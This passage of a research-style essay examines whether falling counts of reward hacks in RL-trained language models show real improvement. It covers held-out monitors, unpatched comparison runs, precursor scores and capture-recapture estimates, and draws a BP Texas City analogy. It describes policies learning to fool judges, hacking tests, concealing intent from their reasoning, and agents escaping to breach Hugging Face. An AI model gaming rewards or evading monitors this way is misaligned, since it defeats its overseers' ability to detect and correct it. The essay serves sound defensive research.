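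The rule compares averages, so it can miss changes that cancel out. If a policy became more confident in its wrong answers and less confident by the same amount in an equal number of right ones, average confidence would not change. Measurements are also noisy, so the researchers suggest ignoring any change smaller than the margin of error. A small study has a wide margin of error, so ignoring these changes makes it more likely to find that nothing else changed.

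The insufficiency theorem shows that audit scores can fail to separate the outcomes, not that they usually do. It also depends on the audit set staying the same when the starting model changes. In the simplified example, evaluators who collected their audit answers from the starting model could measure the correlations and predict all four outcomes. Real training is harder to predict this way, because a policy may end up writing answers that the starting model almost never produced.

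The insufficiency theorem fits better with the common practice of testing a monitor on labelled examples before training, which Wong and colleagues found to be a poor guide to how the monitor would perform. It doesn't cover the policy's own responses, where developers usually count hacks. The sufficiency theorem isn't about counting hacks either, but it is more relevant to counts because it suggests counting exploits that the patch did not target. However, it assumes that evaluators can measure every feature accurately. A developer could count ten kinds of exploit in the trained policy's responses, see no increase in any, and still miss exploits that had become harder to detect.

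### When a falling count is good evidence

A falling visible count does show that exploitation has decreased if detection has improved over the same period. Suppose the checks used to catch 50% of exploits and now catch 80%, and the visible count has gone from 500 to 400. The true count has then gone from 1,000 to 500, so the 20% fall in visible exploits understates the improvement.

Some checks are also very unlikely to miscount hacks. In the *Countdown-Code* puzzle, comparing files revealed every hack, so the visible count equaled the true count whether or not anyone had trained against those hacks.

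Unpatched exploits have sometimes fallen too, including the hacks on ordinary programming problems in *Countdown-Code* and the misbehaviour on Chen and colleagues' held-out benchmarks. These results are much better evidence than a fall in the patched exploit, and they count against any claim that patching always destroys the warning.

It is hard to know whether a particular count qualifies. Detection must have improved on the exploits that the current policy produces, and a better score on stored examples doesn't establish that. An exploit also stops being a clean test once developers use it to choose between patches, even if they never train on it directly. And a fall in one unpatched exploit may reveal little about more severe ones. Denison and colleagues' retraining, which didn't mention reward tampering, made it rarer but didn't eliminate it.

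A better monitor can also make an improving model look worse. If the true number of exploits falls from 1,000 to 500 while the detection rate rises from 10% to 50%, the visible count rises from 100 to 250. A company that publishes only the visible count has a reason to delay improving its monitor.

### BP's injury rates before Texas City

The oil company BP made a similar mistake with a falling count. On 23 March 2005, an explosion at its refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. According to Insurance Journal (2012), contract workers had just returned from a lunch celebrating their excellent record on personal injuries.

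BP set up an independent panel, usually called the Baker Panel, to examine safety at its five US refineries. The panel found that BP had "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign that it was managing the risk of major accidents well enough (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007). Injury rates mostly reflect slips, falls and vehicle accidents. Explosions are so rare that they hardly affect the rate in a normal year.

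According to the panel, BP already knew from three incidents at its complex in Grangemouth, Scotland, in 2000 that injury figures were a poor measure of the risk of a major accident.

Some other figures from Texas City were getting worse. Reported losses of containment, in which material such as oil or gas escapes from the equipment holding it, rose from 399 in 2002 to 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004. But the number of overdue equipment inspections fell from 2,105 to 1,788 over the same period, so BP would have found mixed evidence if it had looked beyond injuries.

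BP's refinery at Cherry Point, in Washington State, is a closer parallel to a falling detection rate. BP's figures showed no overdue inspections there in 2002, yet its own auditors found 207 overdue items that year, including 89 pressure safety valves. The refinery may have dealt with these before it compiled the annual figure. But the Baker Panel's consultants later found more overdue inspections at Cherry Point, and the panel questioned whether the refinery's figures were valid. The panel also thought that BP's safety system probably led to under-reporting of incidents and near misses. It cited a safety standard's warning that organizations may feel pressure to "manage the numbers" if they measure only injuries.

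The comparison with reward exploits fails in several ways. BP's injury rates had improved significantly, and the panel did not attribute this to workers hiding injuries. BP's main mistake was to draw conclusions about explosions from accidents with different causes. Mild and severe reward exploits may have more in common than a fall on the stairs and a refinery explosion. If so, a count of mild exploits would be a better guide to severe ones than BP's injury rate was to explosions.

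In another respect, AI developers are in a worse position than refinery operators, because checking for exploits can change which ones there are to find. Reinforcement learning favours whatever the monitor misses. People at a refinery can under-report problems, but a corroded pipe doesn't change in response to inspections.

BP is also a single case that people remember because of the disaster. The panel noted that other companies relied on injury rates too, and most refineries did not have an explosion like this one. The panel also didn't try to establish what caused the explosion, so its finding doesn't show that interpreting the injury figures better would have prevented it.

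## How can exploits be patched without losing the signal?

Developers can patch an exploit and still find out whether training rewards cheating if they keep some evidence out of training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which concerns reinforcement learning scored by a program, proves why they need such evidence. Two training runs can have identical responses and scores even though every response the program accepted is correct in one run and some are hacks in the other. Correctness affects the record only through the score, so the two records are the same. A monitor that used only the record would raise just as many flags in the run without hacks. Real monitors do better because they use outside knowledge, such as what an overwritten test looks like, but training can gradually remove that advantage.

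### Tests kept out of training

A *held-out measure* tests for exploits, but developers don't use it to train the policy or choose patches. It can be a second monitor or a count of some kind of exploit that nobody has penalized. For instance, a developer might patch padding and flattery but only count how often the policy looks up expected outputs when a test makes them accessible.

Outsiders can run such tests too. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the startup Gray Swan measured reward hacking in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8%. A low rate could mean either that the developer dealt with the cause or that it had already patched exploits like those in the scenarios.

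Held-out measures become biased when developers repeatedly use them to choose between models. Suppose a team compares 20 versions of a model, all of which exploit the reward in 10% of responses, and tests each on 500 responses. By chance alone, the best version will show a rate of about 7.5% on average, so exploitation will appear to have fallen by a quarter. Retesting that version on new responses would correct this.

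Retesting would not correct a second error. The versions may cheat in different ways, and the one with the best score may be using exploits that the monitor tends to miss. Choosing a version by its score is therefore a weak form of training against the monitor. One choice among 20 versions passes on at most $\log_2 20 \approx 4.3$ bits of information from the test, which probably does little harm, but a team that chooses weekly for a year could pass on over 200 bits.

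The usual safeguard is to keep two tests, one for making choices and one that developers use only to report results. If they revise the model until it passes the second test, that test is no longer an independent check and they need another. Chen and colleagues used their held-out benchmark to choose methods, but they still had Petri as a separate test. New tests take work, and developers may run out of new exploits to test. A second monitor can also fail together with the first, as the unused judges did in Wong and colleagues' experiment.

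Developers can check whether training has degraded a probe by running the same text through the original model and the trained policy and comparing the probe's scores. It helps to repeat this throughout training, because testing only the finished model would not show the order in which problems arose. In Wong and colleagues' penalized runs, the policies first found hacks that the probe already missed, and their activations shifted only later.

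A held-out monitor can also flag honest failures as cheating. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) therefore counts these false alarms separately and limits them to 20% of honest failures. Suppose a monitor is exactly at that limit and a model's rate of honest failure drops from 50% to 10% because it has become more capable. False alarms then fall from 10% of responses to 2%. Counting all flags together would make this look like a decline in hacking, even if the model hacked as often as before.

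### Training a copy without the patch

Training a second copy of the model without the patch shows more directly what training still rewards. If the exploit is common in that copy and rare in the patched one, the reward still favours it and only the patch is suppressing it. If it is rare in both, something else has changed, perhaps the model's ability to do the work honestly.

A third copy of the model, trained where the exploit earns no reward, can serve as a control to measure how many apparent hacks would occur anyway. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) uses such a control because even a model trained on the true reward sometimes produces outputs that meet the definition of a hack. If the hacking rate is 40% without the patch, 10% with it and 4% in the control, the faulty reward accounts for 36 percentage points, and the patch has removed 30 of them.

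A single run can be misleading, because some of Wong and colleagues' runs on easier problems never ended in hacking, even without a monitor. They repeated each run ten times with a small model, but few developers could afford to do that with a large one.

The unmonitored runs also helped to show how the monitored policies were getting past the judge. Wong and colleagues had a language model list features of the hacks, then compared how common each feature was with and without the judge. A block of explanation after the code appeared in 5% of hacks without a monitor and 29% with the judge. Printed test cases with labels rose from 5% to 21%. Hacks with these features were only slightly more likely to fool the judge, so the features can't account for all of its misses, but the researchers needed the unmonitored runs to see that the features had become more common.

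Developers can save money by copying a model partway through training. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* made several copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B about 180 steps into training on programming problems whose tests had three loopholes. At that point, roughly 40% of the model's solutions were hacks. Each copy then continued training with a different reward.

In three of the copies, the researchers closed two loopholes and left one open. Sixty steps later, the hack that still worked appeared in 49% to 61% of solutions, depending on which loophole was open, and made up at least 85% of all hacks. This is one of the clearest cases of redirection in the experiments, although the researchers knew all three loopholes beforehand and the policy was already hacking when they closed two of them.

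The researchers trained another copy of the model on an accurate reward. Its hacking rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. After 80 steps they restored the original reward, and hacking returned to 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

A useful test of any patch could therefore be to restore the loophole in a copy and time how long the model takes to exploit it again. Developers would also need to compare that time with the time taken by a model trained just as long on the accurate reward alone, because that model might also find the loophole faster than a beginner, simply because it is better at programming.

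Comparison runs can't reveal an exploit that no check detects, since it would go uncounted in every copy. A short branch may also end before the policy has found the exploit that matters.

### Measuring what the patch did not target

Patches can have side effects that a count of exploits won't show, as when the length penalty made a model overconfident. Lamparth and colleagues recommend that anyone who claims to have corrected a biased reward should measure other features of the trained policy's responses, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy. They derive this from their theorem about what audit scores can't separate. Developers should repeat the comparison with at least two starting models from different families, because the same correction can help one and harm another, and should report how much the correction changed the reward's scale.

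This doesn't have to involve full reinforcement learning each time. Best-of-N selection, which Lamparth and colleagues used to re-test the length corrections, takes less compute. But it can only pick from answers the starting model already produces, so it may miss behaviors that develop over hundreds of training steps.

Lamparth and colleagues say that even a clean result shows only "no substitution within the measured panel". OpenAI, for example, would have needed goblins on its list of measured features to catch them. Measuring more features helps, but it also makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent features, each tested at the usual 5% threshold, there is about a 64% chance that at least one appears to move when nothing has changed.

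A language model that reads responses from both policies and describes their differences can find features that nobody thought to list. Baldo and colleagues used a proposer in much this way to find the habit of beginning replies with "Okay". Developers should then confirm each difference on fresh responses, because otherwise most of what they collect will be coincidences.

### Signs that come before the hacking

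*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* also tested whether a policy shows signs of learning to hack before it hacks often. At intervals during training, the researchers showed the policy a fixed set of hacked solutions and asked whether each one solved the task, whether the tests would accept it and what the tests failed to check. Two judging models rated the answers from 0 to 5. The precursor score is the share of the $n$ hacked solutions on which the policy did well on all three questions:

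$$\Phi = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,C_i \ge 4,\; P_i \ge 4,\; E_i \ge 4\,\big]$$

Here $C_i$ rates its judgement of correctness, $P_i$ its prediction of what the tests accept, and $E_i$ its understanding of the loophole.

The score passed 0.35 at about step 124, some 40 steps before sustained hacking began. It also gave information that the count of visible hacks did not. Among checkpoints (saved versions of the model) that hacked less than 5% of the time, those with a high score were hacking 37% of the time 20 steps later, compared with only 5% for those with a low score. The high-scoring group also ended up hacking more than checkpoints that were already hacking 15% to 30% of the time but had little understanding of the tests, as shown by a low score. Those averaged 25% after the same interval.

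The score is less useful after a patch. It ended at 0.78 in the copy that kept the faulty reward, 0.73 in one with all three loopholes closed and 0.71 in one with an accurate reward. The score shows that the policy still knows how to cheat, which fits with the rapid relapse, but not whether the current training rewards cheating. A good software engineer also knows what a set of tests fails to check, so more capable models might score highly from the start, and the warning would then always be on. The researchers tested only coding tasks with loopholes they already knew about.

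EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried to estimate how often a model would exploit a task while exploits were still too rare to count. The method works as follows:

1. Researchers fine-tune a copy of the model, called the donor, on exploits without any reasoning.
2. The donor writes reasoning for new tasks, which tends to lead towards an exploit.
3. The original model receives the first few words of that reasoning and continues from there.
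4. Each resulting exploit counts for less if the original model would rarely have begun that way by itself.

The estimate for one task is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} E_i\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}$$

where $E_i$ is 1 if attempt $i$ ends in an exploit and 0 otherwise, and $p(y_i)$ and $q(y_i)$ are the probabilities that the original model and the donor would write the opening $y_i$. If the donor writes an opening once in 100 attempts and the original model once in 10,000, an exploit that follows it counts as a hundredth of an exploit.

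Early in training, the estimates were far too low. At the first checkpoint, the method estimated about one exploit in 330 million responses, but the measured rate was about one in 3,400. A developer who trusted the estimate would have thought the training run much safer than it was. Most early exploits seem to have been accidents. At one early checkpoint, 62.5% of them followed reasoning that contained no word like "cheat" or "bypass". The donor's openings usually pointed towards cheating, so they missed the most common way that exploits arose.

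The trend in the estimates was a better guide. Exploiting later exceeded 10% in six of the 16 cases, and the trend over the first two or three checkpoints ranked all six above the other ten. But eight of those ten came from models that had never trained on exploits, which makes them easy to tell apart. The models also learned by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, and EleutherAI says the method still needs testing in real reinforcement learning runs. The method also needs examples of an exploit to train the donor, so it can't warn of a kind that nobody has seen.

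### Estimating what two detectors both missed

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals on two occasions and counting how many they catch both times. Software engineers have used the same idea to estimate how many bugs remain after two people inspect a program. The earlier rough total from METR's two methods also relied on it.

Suppose one detector finds 60 exploits in a set of responses, another finds 50, and 30 are in both lists. The second detector caught 30 of the first one's 60, or half. If it catches half of all exploits, its 50 finds imply a total of

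$$\hat N = \frac{60 \times 50}{30} = 100$$

Together the detectors found 80 different exploits out of an estimated total of about 100, leaving about 20 that neither found. With numbers this small, chance alone gives a 95% interval of roughly 84 to 116 for the total, so the detectors could have missed about 4 to 36.

The estimate will be too low if both detectors miss the same kinds of exploits. If there were another 200 exploits that neither detector could recognize, the three counts would be the same and the estimate would still be 100. A probe and a judging model are probably a better pair than two judging models, because they are less likely to miss the same exploits. But if one detector finds mostly rigged tests and the other mostly invented facts, their lists will hardly overlap and the estimate will be too high. False alarms also raise the estimate, so someone has to check the flags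 by hand before calculating it.

The overlap may be more useful for tracking a monitor over time. In the example, the first detector caught 30 of the 50 cases the second one found, a detection rate of 60%. If it caught only 5 out of 50 after a patch, developers would have good reason to distrust a fall in its count. This works only if they keep the second detector out of training.

No published study seems to have applied the method to reward hacks. Trying it would take little extra work, since many developers already run more than one monitor.

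### What OpenAI says it does

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend preventing automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning, penalizing attempts to exploit the training environment, and tracking whether models recognize that they are being tested.

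Hiding a model's reasoning from graders makes it a kind of held-out measure. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that the reasoning may contain information, such as an intention to misbehave, that training rewards the model for keeping out of its final output. If graders also penalized that information in the reasoning, the model could learn to leave it out there too.

The rule is a guideline, and OpenAI has not always followed it. It disclosed that graders had accidentally seen the reasoning during some of the training for recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examined the evidence that this had not made the reasoning less informative, and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

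Following the rule may not be enough, either. Wong and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Drori and colleagues, which found that grading only the outputs could also make a model's reasoning less revealing. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that reinforcement learning at the scale of its frontier models did not meaningfully reduce what monitors could learn from reasoning. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* found a decline when the reward was faulty. Both results could be right if most of OpenAI's rewards were sound. Reasoning is also an incomplete record. In the precursor experiment, the policy's answers to direct questions showed that it understood the loophole, but its reasoning often didn't mention it, with a gap of about a third.

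OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a monitoring system in which activation probes pass suspicious cases to a reviewing model, then to investigating agents, and sometimes to a human responder. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system now covers all frontier reinforcement learning runs. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

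The replay is a good result on a known case, but it isn't a held-out test because OpenAI expanded the system after the incident. OpenAI's audits of current internal traffic are closer to a held-out test. OpenAI has also released many of its tests of how well monitors can read a model's reasoning. Some of these tests rely on private or restricted data, so they are harder for outsiders to repeat but should also take longer to leak into training.

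In November, OpenAI agreed to give four outside organizations access to its models and records. One of them, Apollo Research, will receive training checkpoints and records of training interventions, and will assess whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Those records could supply the list of earlier patches that the investigation of the breach lacked. Thezvi complains that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

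### Is it wrong to leave an exploit unpatched?

Leaving a known exploit in a model in public use for the sake of a measurement seems wrong, because it lets the exploit harm people. Nobody should have kept GPT-4o's flattery going in April 2025, for example, to preserve a statistic. Developers can instead keep an unpatched comparison copy in the laboratory and patch the released model on the same day they start training the copy.

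Leaving a loophole in the training environment of the released model is harder to defend, because the policy would keep earning reward for cheating and might learn worse behavior, as Beigi and colleagues' sycophantic policy did. A held-out exploit should appear only in tests whose results never affect the reward, so that the policy learns nothing from using it. If the tests show that the exploit is common enough to harm users, developers should patch it and find another to watch.

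The objection also applies to severe exploits inside the laboratory. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in a research environment, and an unpatched copy of an equally capable model could do the same. A smaller model would be safer to experiment on, but it may never discover the exploits that a larger one finds.

If a comparison run is too dangerous or expensive, developers can at least save a checkpoint and a sample of responses before each patch, along with a dated note of what they changed. This barely delays the patch and would let someone make the comparison later.
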